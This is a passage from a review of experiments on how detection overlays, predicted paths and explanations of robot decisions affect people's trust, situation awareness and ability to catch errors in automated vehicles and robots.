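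Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, built a display of this kind from recorded drives. They ran each video through a segmentation network and a second network that estimates pedestrians' intentions, then overlaid both results on the original footage frame by frame. The second network sometimes detected several implausible poses for one person, which made the icons flicker, so the researchers deleted boxes that overlapped almost completely. This reduced the flicker but also removed a sign of the software's uncertainty.

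Each kind of mark can expose some errors and not others.

| Mark | Errors a careful viewer can spot | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Box | A box around nothing, a wrong label, a visible person without a box | An object that both the software and the viewer have missed; a wrong distance |
| Colour by class | A statue coloured as a person, a person left uncoloured | The same, and two people treated as one |
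| Predicted path or intention | A forecast that the person or vehicle has already proved wrong | A wrong forecast that has not yet failed; the future of any undetected object |
| Car's planned path | A path that leads into an obstacle | Whether the marked objects influenced the plan |

Missed objects are often the most dangerous errors and the hardest to notice. The viewer has to find the object unaided and then see that it has no mark. If the object is behind a van or outside the camera's field of view, nothing on the screen shows the error.

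### Colouring people, vehicles and signs

In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (2021), Colley, Eder and colleagues showed 32 people a simulated city ride of about 50 seconds in five versions. One version had no marks. The other four had coloured marks on either road users alone or road users and signposts. These marks appeared either on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard or directly on the objects, as if the windscreen were an augmented-reality display. The simulation made no errors in colouring the objects.

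People preferred the windscreen to the tablet. With the windscreen, they also trusted the car more and rated their workload lower. Colley and colleagues suggest that tablet users had to match each mark to the scene outside, much as Nielsen and colleagues' drivers had to match a map to a separate video. Compared with no marks, the full windscreen display raised self-rated situation awareness from 16.3 to 19.6 and trust from 4.29 to 5.17, though the rise in trust narrowly missed statistical significance.

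Participants also thought the car was worse at recognising signposts when the windscreen marked only road users than when it marked signs too. Leaving signs unmarked to reduce clutter may therefore lead people to believe that the car can't recognise them. When asked how far away the car detected objects, participants guessed about 30 metres for road users and 35 for signs. The correct distance was 35 metres, and the display made no significant difference to their guesses.

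Another 41 people watched a three-and-a-half-minute drive through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany, once without marks and once with a windscreen overlay from a real segmentation network. The network made mistakes, and its colours flickered. Colley and colleagues kept the flicker to convey the network's uncertainty.

Participants rated their situation awareness at 21.0 with the overlay and 16.6 without it. The demand part of the rating did not change, so the gain came from their reports that they understood more and had more attention to spare. Nobody tested whether they did understand more. They also rated the car's recognition more highly with the overlay, although only the overlay showed them the car's mistakes.

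Average trust was almost identical without the overlay (3.31) and with it (3.32). One participant wrote that the overlay "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works", and that without it they had trusted the car too much. The average may have barely changed because trust fell for people like this one and rose for others. The study did not compare anyone's trust with the network's error rate on that drive, so even individual results would not show whose trust was appropriate.

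### Adding predictions and plans

Driving software detects objects, predicts what they will do and then plans a manoeuvre. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, tested a display for each of these steps. They divided 216 people in the United States into eight groups, one for each combination of displays, from none to all three. Each person watched one video of a ride through central Ulm.

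The detection display coloured people and cyclists red, vehicles blue and signposts yellow. The prediction display put a circle above each pedestrian, light blue for those expected to stay on the pavement, dark blue for those expected to cross and yellow for unclear cases. It also drew arrows ahead of other vehicles, and the arrows turned from blue to pink as certainty fell. The planning display drew the same arrows for the participant's own car. Real networks produced the colouring and the circles, but the researchers added all the arrows by hand in a video editor, so the arrows don't represent a real system's forecasts or confidence.

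| Display | Rating | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Car recognises all pedestrians (1–7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Prediction | Car recognises all vehicles (1–7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Prediction | Car steers perfectly (1–7) | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| Prediction | Too many marks on the screen (1–7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Prediction | Mental workload (1–20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Car's own path | Trust (1–5) | 3.54 | 3.11 |

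People disliked the prediction display, and those who saw it rated the whole car lower, even its steering, although everyone watched the same drive. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which an impression of one attribute spreads to others. Some of the circles were wrong, and people may have taken them as evidence about unrelated abilities. The researchers also suspect that the circles made people compare their own guess about each pedestrian with the software's, which would explain the extra workload. An earlier virtual-reality study by some of the same researchers, *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition*, found that showing pedestrians' intentions increased trust, so the idea isn't bound to fail.

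The effect of showing the car's path also depended on whether people could see the detected objects. Without the objects, the path made the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear than showing no path, but with them it made the reasons clearer. The differences were small but make sense, because a path that bends around an unmarked cyclist doesn't show whether the car changed course for the cyclist.

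Colley and colleagues concluded that participants overtrusted the car. Almost no display raised the ratings above those of the group that saw no marks, and several lowered them. The researchers reasoned that people who saw no marks had either already judged the car correctly or relied on it without understanding it. Participants reported only a moderate interest in automated cars, so the researchers thought they were unlikely to know enough to judge correctly.

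That guess is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The researchers did not compare people's ratings with the number of pedestrians the network missed, so they couldn't tell whether a rating was too high. The halo effect also weakens the argument. If a confusing circle lowers people's opinion of the steering, a lower rating may reflect irritation with the display rather than a better understanding of the car's limits.

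The paper recommends showing all three levels together and letting people switch parts off, on the grounds that the extra information did no significant harm. But its results for workload and clutter are a reason to start with less on the screen.

### Drawing uncertain paths

Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, looked for a better way to draw a predicted path that becomes less certain with distance. In a simulated ride, 280 people saw either no paths or one of twelve designs. The designs combined three shapes (a line, a double line and a widening cone) with two ways to show falling certainty (changing from blue to red, and fading out). Trust, workload, perceived safety and overall situation awareness did not differ significantly between any of the designs and the version without paths.

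The researchers chose a single line that turned from blue to red, partly because people rated their understanding lower when the lines faded. They say in the abstract that colour conveys uncertainty best, but they measured how well people felt they understood the system and didn't ask anyone to read off how certain a given forecast was.

Another 238 people watched a nearly seven-minute drive recorded with a research car. For each nearby vehicle, the software calculated six possible movements over the next three seconds, and the display drew only the most probable one. Some people saw these forecasts, some saw their own car's planned path, and others saw both or neither.

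Trust was higher when the car's own path was shown (3.71 on a five-point scale) than when it wasn't (3.41). In 2022, a drawing of the path had lowered trust by a similar amount on the same scale. The newer drive was through a calmer town, and software calculated its path, whereas a video editor had drawn the earlier one. Either difference might explain the reversal. Designers can't assume that showing a planned path will consistently raise or lower trust.

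The forecasts for other vehicles raised people's ratings of the car's steering (from 5.51 to 5.93) and of its braking and acceleration. They did not raise ratings of its ability to predict other vehicles, the only ability the forecasts displayed. This time, a halo effect may have raised the car's ratings. The abstract also reports that the forecasts improved perceived safety, but the results section reports no significant difference (p = 0.05).

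Several participants were astonished at how good the predictions were. In a standard benchmark, however, the network's forecasts ended an average of 4.19 metres from the vehicle's actual position. The recorded drive may have been easier than the benchmark, but viewers had little means of checking the predictions. They would have had to remember where a line ended and compare that with the vehicle's position three seconds later, while new lines kept appearing.

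### Watching the same errors for three days

First impressions of an overlay might fade, so Jansen and colleagues showed 50 people videos of a morning and an evening commute on each of three days. The overlay coloured road users and signs and put intention icons above pedestrians. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and people felt safer. Their self-rated situation awareness did not change.

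The errors remained visible throughout. Of the 25 people who wrote comments, 10 complained about incorrect marks. One saw a statue marked as a person, and another noticed that the software had missed several people at a bus stop and recognised a moped rider only near the end of the ride. The researchers hope that repeated exposure gives people realistic expectations. This exposure may also have taught participants that the errors don't matter, because the car in the video never hit anything. Everybody saw overlays, so the study can't show whether trust would have grown as much without them.

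### Boxes with known errors

To find out whether trust follows a system's quality, an experimenter has to vary the quality. De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, did this with a simpler task, counting the sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs. About 36 people saw each kind of mark. The researchers degraded correct boxes instead of using a real detector. They moved each box until its overlap score was 0.5, added as many false boxes as there were real ones, or removed half the boxes. They also tried replacing each box with a dot at its centre.

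| Marks shown | Average counting error | Time per picture (seconds) | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Misplaced boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| Half the boxes false | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 |
| Correct dots | 0.7 | 15.8 | 57.7 |
| Misplaced dots | 1.5 | 18.5 | 63.7 |

Misplaced boxes did not significantly lower accuracy or trust, but people took almost 13 seconds longer per picture. False and missing boxes lowered both. De Witte and colleagues conclude that developers whose software marks objects for people should worry more about false and missed detections than about exact positions.

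People's trust in the system also didn't match how much it helped them. People whose pictures lacked half the boxes gave the system the lowest trust score, yet they counted more accurately than people with no boxes. They spent no longer on each picture than people with correct boxes, so they don't seem to have searched much harder for the unmarked creatures. Dots halved the counting error compared with boxes, probably because crowded boxes overlap and form extra rectangles, but they didn't increase trust.

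The finding about misplaced boxes may not hold for vehicles. A count of fish stays the same wherever the boxes are, but moving a pedestrian's box by a third of its width could make that person appear to be on the road instead of the kerb. The missed detections in the experiment were also much easier to notice than those an operator would face. Someone who sees half the fish unmarked knows at once that the system is poor, while an operator may watch hours of correct marks before the software misses one pedestrian.

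### Choosing the style of mark

The best style of mark seems to depend on the scene. *Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Peillard and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies that used recorded videos. One compared boxes, spotlights, arrows, a zoomed view, segmentation and no marks in five driving scenarios. Boxes and spotlights worked better than other styles when an object was partly hidden or the situation was ambiguous.

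In another of the studies, showing a single predicted path increased trust and perceived safety the most, while people found several possible destinations less clear. But when software has calculated six possible movements, drawing only one makes the forecast look more certain than it is. Tran and colleagues also compared two positions for the estimated time until contact with an object. People trusted the car more, felt safer and found objects easier to detect when the estimate was attached to the object in the scene than when it stayed in a fixed place on the screen.

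In remote driving, segmentation could replace part of the video image, because a frame with large areas of uniform colour needs less data than a photograph and so takes less time to transmit. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* (2025) reports two experiments on hazard perception and situation awareness. People usually did as well with scenes in which only selected types of object were coloured as with the realistic view, and sometimes better.

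Replacing the picture, unlike adding marks to it, can hide the software's mistakes from the operator. If the software mistakes a person for road and paints them as road, the operator can no longer see the person and correct the mistake. Colouring only some types of object reduces this risk, provided the rest of the picture is left unaltered.

### Passengers are not operators

Participants in the Colley studies, and in the three-day study that followed, watched recordings and imagined they were passengers. They could not brake, steer or ask the car to wait. Overlooking an unmarked cyclist had no consequences for them, and the researchers could not tell when it happened. The questionnaires measured how people felt about the car and its display, not whether they would have intervened when the display revealed an error.

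Displays for passengers and operators also have different aims. Colley and colleagues expected passengers with good situation awareness to be less inclined to take over, and counted this as a benefit because the automation could then drive without interruption. An operator has to take over when the car is wrong, so a display that stopped people from ever taking over could succeed with passengers and still fail with operators.

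Online video lets researchers recruit hundreds of people, show them all exactly the same drive and use the output of real networks without endangering anyone. Remote operators also look at screens, so the format is closer to their work than to a passenger's ride. But not everyone watches carefully. In the 2023 study with real footage, Colley and colleagues recruited 362 people and excluded about a third for failing attention checks.

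Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024), in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, simulated the operator's job more closely. They seated 37 people at a remote-driving station with three large monitors, a steering wheel and pedals, and asked them to react to 30-second street videos as they would in real traffic. Some videos had no support, some had boxes around potential hazards, and some had both boxes and a warning sign.

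People found the task easier with boxes (2.2 on a seven-point difficulty scale, against 2.7 without) and were more likely to name the hazard correctly, though this second gain was significant only for indirect clues, such as an empty pushchair beside a trailer, which suggests that a child may be near. Even then, six people found the boxes misleading because they saw an object marked and didn't understand why it mattered.

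The researchers recorded reaction times and gaze but did not analyse them in the paper, so it doesn't show whether the boxes made people brake sooner. Another simulator study, *The Effect of Augmented Reality Cues on Glance Behavior and Driver-Initiated Takeover*, examined glances and takeovers while marks highlighted pedestrians and vehicles at intersections, but it had only eight drivers.

Neither experiment appears to have included a hazard that the software failed to mark. Operators who replay a marked recording after a mission have time to search for unmarked hazards. During the mission they have only seconds, and they may have stopped looking outside the boxes if every earlier hazard was marked. An experiment could test this by leaving one pedestrian unmarked after a long run of correct boxes and measuring how soon participants brake, compared with people who have seen no boxes.

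## Experiments on explaining a robot's decisions and plans

Boxes and coloured silhouettes show what a robot has recognised, but not why it stops, turns or waits. To understand that, an operator needs information about the robot's priorities, reasons or plans. Researchers have tried conveying this through live diagrams, written and spoken sentences, and graphics drawn on the scene. In most of their experiments, they ask people how much they trust the robot. In the more useful ones, they also check what people know about the robot or how they use its advice.

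### A live display of priorities

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested a simple display of a robot's decisions. Their robot, R5, was a small tracked vehicle built from cheap hobby electronics that searched an enclosed pen for people. Its control program contained six "drives", or goals, each with a priority and a condition that had to hold before it could take over. From the top, they were:

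- Sleep, which shuts the robot down for a while to save its battery. Its priority starts low and climbs until the robot has slept.
- Protect Motors, which stops the robot and signals for help if the motors draw too much current.
- Moving So Look, which keeps the sensors scanning ahead while the robot moves.
- Detect Human, which starts when the robot is near an obstacle and senses heat that might come from a person. The robot moves about and flashes coloured lights to get the person to move, which confirms the detection.
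- Emergency Avoid, which backs the robot away from a close obstacle and turns it.
- Roam, which drives the robot around whenever it is awake.

The display showed each drive as a labelled box that lit up when the drive became active. Nobody explained the boxes to the viewers. If the robot sensed heat beside a wall, they saw the Detect Human box light up just as the robot's lights began to flash.

Forty-five people watched a five-minute video of the robot and a researcher in the pen, and 23 of them also saw the display. Another 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol, and 27 of them also saw the display on a monitor. Viewers then explained in their own words what the robot was trying to do, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the researcher was doing. A marker who didn't know which group a viewer was in gave each answer 0 points if it was wrong, 1 if it was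 partly right and 2 if it was right.

In the video experiment, the average score was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it. The maximum was 6, because Wortham and colleagues dropped the question about stopping after finding that people couldn't tell which stops it referred to. At the science centre, the averages were 1.89 without the display and 3.52 with it. The paper gives the maximum there as 6 too, but the researchers had restored the fourth question in a reworded form, which should have made it 8. This doesn't affect the gap between the groups, but the share of the robot's behaviour that people understood may be smaller than scores out of 6 suggest.

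Some of the gain may come from reading the labels. The label "Detect Human" is almost the answer to the question about the lights, and visitors to the science centre could keep watching while they filled in the form. An operator who always has the display would benefit in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that people would understand the robot after the display was removed.

The display also helped some people much more than others. Scores varied more with it than without it. Even with the display, some viewers with science or engineering degrees guessed that the robot was mapping the room in three dimensions, looking for certain colours or preparing to throw something into a bucket. The Sleep box lit up whenever the robot went dark and still, but only one person who saw it in the video worked out that the robot was sleeping.

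Whether people thought they understood the robot did not reliably predict these scores. In the video experiment, 68% of people without the display and 74% of those with it said they understood what the robot was trying to do, although the second group's answers were far more accurate. At the science centre, the figures were 50% without the display and 89% with it. Video viewers who saw the display were also more likely to say that the robot was "thinking" (65%, against 36%). This surprised the researchers, who had expected that showing how the robot worked would discourage such descriptions. The difference was not significant among people who watched the real robot.

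### Turning a calculation into a sentence

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill had people decide whether to follow a robot's advice in a simulated military mission, where bad advice could get them killed. R5's viewers, by contrast, had nothing to decide. The researchers also wanted to generate the explanations directly from the robot's own calculations instead of having a person write them.

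Their robot makes decisions with a partially observable Markov decision problem, or POMDP, a mathematical model for acting under uncertainty. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, the possible sensor readings, the probability of each reading in each state, and a reward that scores how good each state is. The robot can't observe the true state directly, so its software keeps a probability for each possible state, updates it after every sensor reading, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

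Suppose the robot is scouting a doctor's office for its human teammate, and the software starts with a 20% probability that gunmen are inside. The camera misses gunmen 30% of the time and never reports any who aren't there. It now reports no gunmen. Either gunmen are there and the camera missed them (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), or the office is safe (0.8). The probability of gunmen is therefore 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.8), or about 7%.

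The software then compares its two possible recommendations. Protective gear takes a minute to put on and take off. Going in without it saves that minute, but if there are gunmen, the teammate dies and the team has to search the whole town again. If starting again costs ten minutes, the expected loss is 7% of ten minutes, or about 42 seconds. That is less than a minute, so the robot declares the office safe. If the camera missed gunmen half the time, the probability would be 11% and the expected loss 67 seconds, and the robot would declare the office dangerous. (These numbers are only an illustration, and the real model also rewards the robot directly for keeping its teammate healthy.)

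Each part of the calculation can fill a gap in a sentence written in advance. For the doctor's office, the sentences would look roughly like this:

| Part of the model | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Action | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Probability of the state | "I am 93% confident about this assessment." |
| Probability of an outcome | "There is a 7% chance of injury without protective gear." |
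| Sensor reading | "My camera has not detected any armed gunmen." |
| Reliability of the sensor | "My camera will miss armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Reward | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

These sentences use the same numbers that produced the decision, unlike explanations that come from a second, approximate model. They can still mislead if the numbers are wrong. If the camera is broken and never detects anyone, a report that nobody is there provides no information, so the probability of gunmen should stay at 20%. A robot whose software still assumes a working camera will say it is 93% confident when it should be 80% confident.

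### Helping people overrule a faulty robot

In the experiment, 140 people recruited online each went on three missions with one simulated robot, searching eight buildings per mission. The robot first scanned each building with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The person chose whether to put on protective gear, and found out on entering whether the robot had been right.

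In half the conditions, the robot was always right. In the rest, a faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen, and about one recommendation in six was wrong. In every error, the robot called an unsafe building safe. Some people received only the recommendation. Others also received the robot's confidence as a percentage, or a report of what each of its three sensors had found.

In a second paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, the same three researchers (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) added a group whose robot reported on its chemical sensor and camera but not its microphone. The results for the other groups are the same as in the first paper, so the second isn't an independent replication. These are the averages for the faulty robot, with the faultless one for comparison.

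| Robot | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Claimed understanding (1–7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74% | 72% | 52% |
| Faulty | Two sensors | 4.28 | 4.46 | 77% | 74% | 43% |
| Faulty | Three sensors | 6.07 | 5.71 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Faultless | None | 6.39 | 5.82 | 93% | 93% | 77% |
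| Faultless | Three sensors | 6.57 | 6.27 | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Faultless | Confidence | 6.18 | 5.53 | 88% | 88% | 95% |

A person who always obeyed the faulty robot would have made the correct choice about 83% of the time. People who received no explanation did worse, and people who received confidence levels or three sensor reports did better. Explanations made no significant difference with the faultless robot.

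The papers don't report separately how often people followed good and bad advice, but both rates can be estimated from the averages. If *r* is the share of all decisions in which people followed correct advice, and *w* the share in which they followed wrong advice, then they followed advice in *r* + *w* of decisions. The advice was wrong in 16.7% of decisions, so people rejected wrong advice in 16.7% − *w* and decided correctly in *r* + 16.7% − *w*. For the group without explanations, the unrounded averages give *r* + *w* = 74.2% and *r* + 16.7% − *w* = 71.9%, so *r* is about 65% and *w* about 9.5%. This group therefore followed roughly 78% of the good advice and 57% of the bad.

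By the same calculation, people given confidence levels followed 96% of the good advice and 28% of the bad, and people given three sensor reports followed 91% and 34%. These estimates assume that one recommendation in six was wrong in every group, which may not be exactly true, since people who died had to search buildings again. But the differences are large, and explanations made people more willing to follow the robot when it was right and less willing when it was wrong. Explanations that only signaled competence would have made people more willing to follow it in both cases.

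People may have managed this by learning to put the gear on whenever the robot's confidence dropped below some level, or whenever its microphone and camera disagreed. When the camera failed, the microphone could still pick up hostile voices, and the conflicting evidence lowered the robot's confidence.

The two-sensor report didn't offer that opportunity. If the camera found nobody, a person who doubted the camera still couldn't tell whether anyone was there. With this report, people made no more correct decisions than with no explanation, and trusted the robot no more. It was the longest message, because it also stated whether to wear the gear. If people trusted a robot simply for offering reasons, they should have trusted this one. Their trust seems to have depended on whether the explanation helped them decide.

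The trust ratings are harder to defend. People who received useful explanations rated the faulty robot's ability at just over 6 out of 7, about the same as people rated the faultless robot, even though its camera was no better than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted it because its messages had made it more useful, which is reasonable if they were rating the robot and its messages together. That trust would become dangerous if somebody stopped reading the messages, because the recommendation alone was still wrong one time in six.

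The ratings of understanding are no more reliable. People who saw only a percentage said they understood how the robot made its decisions, although a percentage doesn't show this. They couldn't have known that the camera was at fault, so they couldn't have asked anyone to repair it. People also claimed to understand the faultless robot much better than the faulty one when neither robot explained anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only claimed understanding. They propose asking people to choose between a chemical suit and body armour, which would show whether people knew what kind of danger the robot was likely to miss.

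The timing of recruitment and the exclusion of some participants weaken the comparison. Wang and colleagues report that they first ran the group given no explanation and the group given two sensor reports, then added the other two explanations after seeing the early results. The main comparison is therefore partly between people recruited at different times. All 18 people they excluded for incomplete data had received explanations. If the least careful participants gave up when they had more to read, those who remained would look better than the group with no explanation. Both problems could have inflated the rise in completed missions from about half to nearly all, but neither seems large enough to account for it.

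### More trust in the same bottle-opening robot

The faulty scout became more useful when it gave explanations, but in several other experiments, explanations changed people's trust in a robot whose performance stayed the same.

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps that had to be pushed or pinched before they would turn. The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. Its symbolic planner learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. Its haptic model used the forces on the gripper to predict what a person would do next. A third method combined the two.

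The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times with each method. It succeeded significantly more often with the planner and the haptic model combined than with either alone, and the two didn't differ significantly from each other overall. The planner did slightly better on a bottle with no lock, and the haptic model did better on the bottle that needed pinching, where the feel of the cap matters most.

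The researchers then showed 150 people videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. One group saw only the videos. The other groups also saw either the planner's sequence of actions as it unfolded, a picture of the forces on the gripper, both of these, or a written summary at the end. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Afterwards, they watched new videos without explanations and predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

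| Explanation | Trust, compared with no explanation | Predictions, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of actions | Higher | More accurate |
| Forces on the gripper | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | Higher | More accurate |
| Written summary | No significant difference | More accurate |

The method that worked best was therefore also the one whose explanation people trusted most. Edmonds and colleagues emphasise that the robot needed its sense of touch to open the harder bottles, but that displaying the forces it sensed did little for people's trust. This contrast is uncertain, because trust was not significantly lower in the group that saw the forces than in the group that saw the actions. Only the group that saw the actions differed reliably from the people who saw no explanation, which is weaker evidence than a difference between the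 two groups.

The experiment does not show that the extra trust was deserved. All the groups had watched the same success and the same failure, so they had equal evidence of what the robot could do. The researchers compared the ratings with each other, not with how often the robot opened the bottle. A rating of 80 might be too high or too low, depending on how often the robot fails with the locked caps.

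The predictions are better evidence that explanations helped, because they had right answers and people made them without the display. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust what they can predict. But somebody who correctly predicts that a robot will twist a cap without pushing it first has a good reason to distrust it. Prediction is a better measure of people's mental model of the robot than of their trust in it. The written summary helped people predict the robot without making them trust it more, so it would have seemed useless in a study that measured only trust.

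### A detour with a reason

Robots sometimes make a good decision that looks like a mistake. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had 82 people, most of them students, follow a four-legged robot through a simulated landscape to collect supplies that a helicopter would drop at a fixed time. In a training mission, the robot took the planned route across a bridge. In the real mission, it turned off early. Half the participants heard a computer voice that gave regular updates and explained that the robot had found a faster route because the river had dried up, while for the rest the robot said nothing when it turned. Participants couldn't see the river from that point, so they couldn't check whether it was dry.

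Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four moments: before the detour, after it, just before they learned the outcome, and at the end. Trust fell after the detour when the robot didn't explain it but remained stable when it did, leaving the groups 1.2 points apart. At the end, half of each group learned from a message that the shortcut had brought them to the supplies two minutes early. The others learned that the riverbed was full of quicksand, they had missed the helicopter, and the mission had failed.

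The explanation helped preserve trust when the robot took an unexpected detour. Kox and colleagues had expected it to reduce the loss of trust when the detour ended in failure, but trust fell by about as much with or without the explanation. Success raised trust in both cases. People who had heard the explanation still gave higher trust ratings at the end, by 0.8 points on average, because they had started from a higher level.

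Before the outcome, the robot that explained its shortcut deserved more trust than the silent one only if its explanation was true. When the shortcut worked, the explanation prevented the unwarranted loss of trust that the silent robot suffered. The explanation was false when the shortcut failed, because the riverbed had not fully dried up, but people heard the same sentence in both cases and trusted it equally. A supervisor of the failing robot would have done better to be suspicious and ask for evidence, such as a picture of the riverbed. The explanation therefore made trust more stable but did not match it more closely to the robot's performance.

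Participants also had to follow the robot wherever it went, so the study can't show whether those who lost trust would have taken over. Only the robot that explained its decisions had a voice, and a voice alone might make a robot seem more trustworthy. The training mission suggests that it didn't, since the same voice gave updates there and had no measurable effect on trust while everything went to plan. The updates didn't increase workload or make participants worse at counting coloured barrels along the way, which suggests that short, well-timed explanations need not be distracting.

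### Leaving the robot alone

An operator who trusts a robot should be able to look away from it and do something else. Researchers use the term "neglect tolerance" for how well a robot can be left alone in this way. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) used it to study trust through behaviour as well as questionnaires.

Sixty people played Snake, a computer game that needs constant steering, while a toy robot drove across a large map beside them for about a minute. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain type of square, such as water. Half were also told that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Each person saw three trials, each with a different map and what they believed was a different robot. The robot entered a forbidden square in two trials and made no mistakes in the other.

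The researchers inferred from the game how long people looked away, rather than timing it, reasoning that people who watch the robot press fewer keys and crash more often. By this measure, the explanation made no overall difference. It appeared to help on the first two maps, where people who had received it pressed more keys and crashed less, but not on the third. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that explanations help while a robot is new, before people have learned from watching it.

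That conclusion needs more evidence. The effect of the explanation differed significantly across the three maps, but the groups did not differ significantly on any single map. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so the effect might have faded because people got used to the robot or because the third map was different.

The explanation made the robot sound more reliable than it was, because it described what the programmers intended, and the robot broke the rule in two out of three trials. But almost everyone noticed the errors, and people with the explanation reported them as quickly as people without it. If those with the explanation did play the game more freely at first, their monitoring of the robot didn't suffer. This was an easy test, though, because the robot only drove across a tabletop for a minute and made at most one obvious error. The same willingness to look away might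 be harmful with a robot that fails rarely and less visibly.

None of this appeared in the questionnaire answers. Errors lowered people's ratings of the robot. The explanation had no general effect on those ratings, but it did influence how people interpreted a mistake. Those who knew the robot was supposed to avoid the squares were more likely to say it was malfunctioning when it entered one than when it made no mistakes. An operator who knows what a robot is meant to do can judge its behavior against that, which could be more valuable than any change in trust.

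### Drawing the plan on a phone

A display can show where the robot is about to go instead of explaining its decision in words. A phone app from Bowling Green State University and New York University draws a mobile robot's plan over the phone's camera image. One view marks the robot's destination with a pin, and another shows its route as a line of dots. A third shows a virtual copy of the robot moving along the route, surrounded by a zone that people should stay out of.

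In *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, its 2026 announcement of the study, NYU Tandon reports that 58 people watched scenes in the app and answered questions based on SAGAT. They had to identify the robot's goal, spot obstacles, judge whether an object would get in the robot's way, and predict which areas would stay safe to stand in. They averaged 86.5%, and more than 96% said the app had improved their understanding of the robot's intentions.

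The announcement describes the result as a significant improvement, but it mentions no group that answered the questions without the app. Without that comparison, the study doesn't show how much better people predict the robot with the app than by looking at the robot and the room. It does show that people can read a plan from an ordinary phone, without a special headset. Some of the questions asked for things the app draws on the screen, such as the robot's destination, so a good score on those shows that the graphics are legible. The questions about obstacles and safe areas are more demanding, because people have to work out how the route relates to the room.

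### Showing a robot arm's guess about its user

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, did include people working without a display. They studied shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot steer at the same time. The person moves a robot arm with a joystick, and the software guesses which object they want and helps the arm towards it. The arm's movement is a weighted average of the two:

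movement = (1 − α) × person's input + α × robot's input

The weight α goes from 0 to 1 and rises as the software becomes more confident in its guess. Suppose somebody uses the joystick to move the arm right at 10 centimetres per second towards a bottle, but the software guesses that they want a cup on the left and commands the same speed in that direction. If α is 0.7, the arm's velocity is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, or 4 centimetres per second to the left. The person sees the arm go the wrong way and has to work out why.

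The displays revealed the guess in one of four ways. A screen showed either a single box around the guessed object, or boxes around every candidate, each with a confidence score and a colour from red to green. A voice in the user's headphones either named the object whenever the guess changed, or read out the confidence score for every object above 40%. Twenty-five people used all four displays, shared autonomy with no display, and a plain joystick with no help from the robot. They put groceries on shelves and sorted rubbish from a cluttered table into recycling bins.

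In both tasks, the software's guess matched the assigned object more of the time, and changed less often, with any of the four displays than with none. The software worked the same way throughout, so the difference must have come from how people moved the joystick. When they could see or hear a wrong guess, they could correct it early, and when the guess was right, they had no reason to make movements that might change it. Belsare and colleagues found no significant differences between the four displays on either measure, so showing the full list of probabilities had no measurable benefit over naming one object.

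People's opinions differed much more than their performance. They said they understood and trusted the robot more with pictures than with speech. When asked to pick a favourite, 52% chose the detailed picture for shelving, but only 16% chose it for sorting, where 48% preferred the single box. One participant who had liked the confidence numbers in the first task didn't look at them in the second. Hardly anyone chose the detailed speech, which continued while people were trying to steer. These preferences fit the idea that detail becomes a burden as the scene gets busier, although the extra detail didn't measurably harm people's control of the arm.

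Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Some of that increase was probably deserved, since the software's guesses about the user were better with the box. The other three displays also improved its guesses in that task, but without a reliable increase in trust, so trust ratings alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

The results may depend on how closely the person and the robot worked together. Someone using a joystick can see within a second or two whether a correction has worked, and can keep adjusting. An operator who accepts or rejects plans for several vehicles at once doesn't get this continuous feedback and has to judge each plan before seeing its outcome.

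## Simulated supervision of uninhabited vehicles

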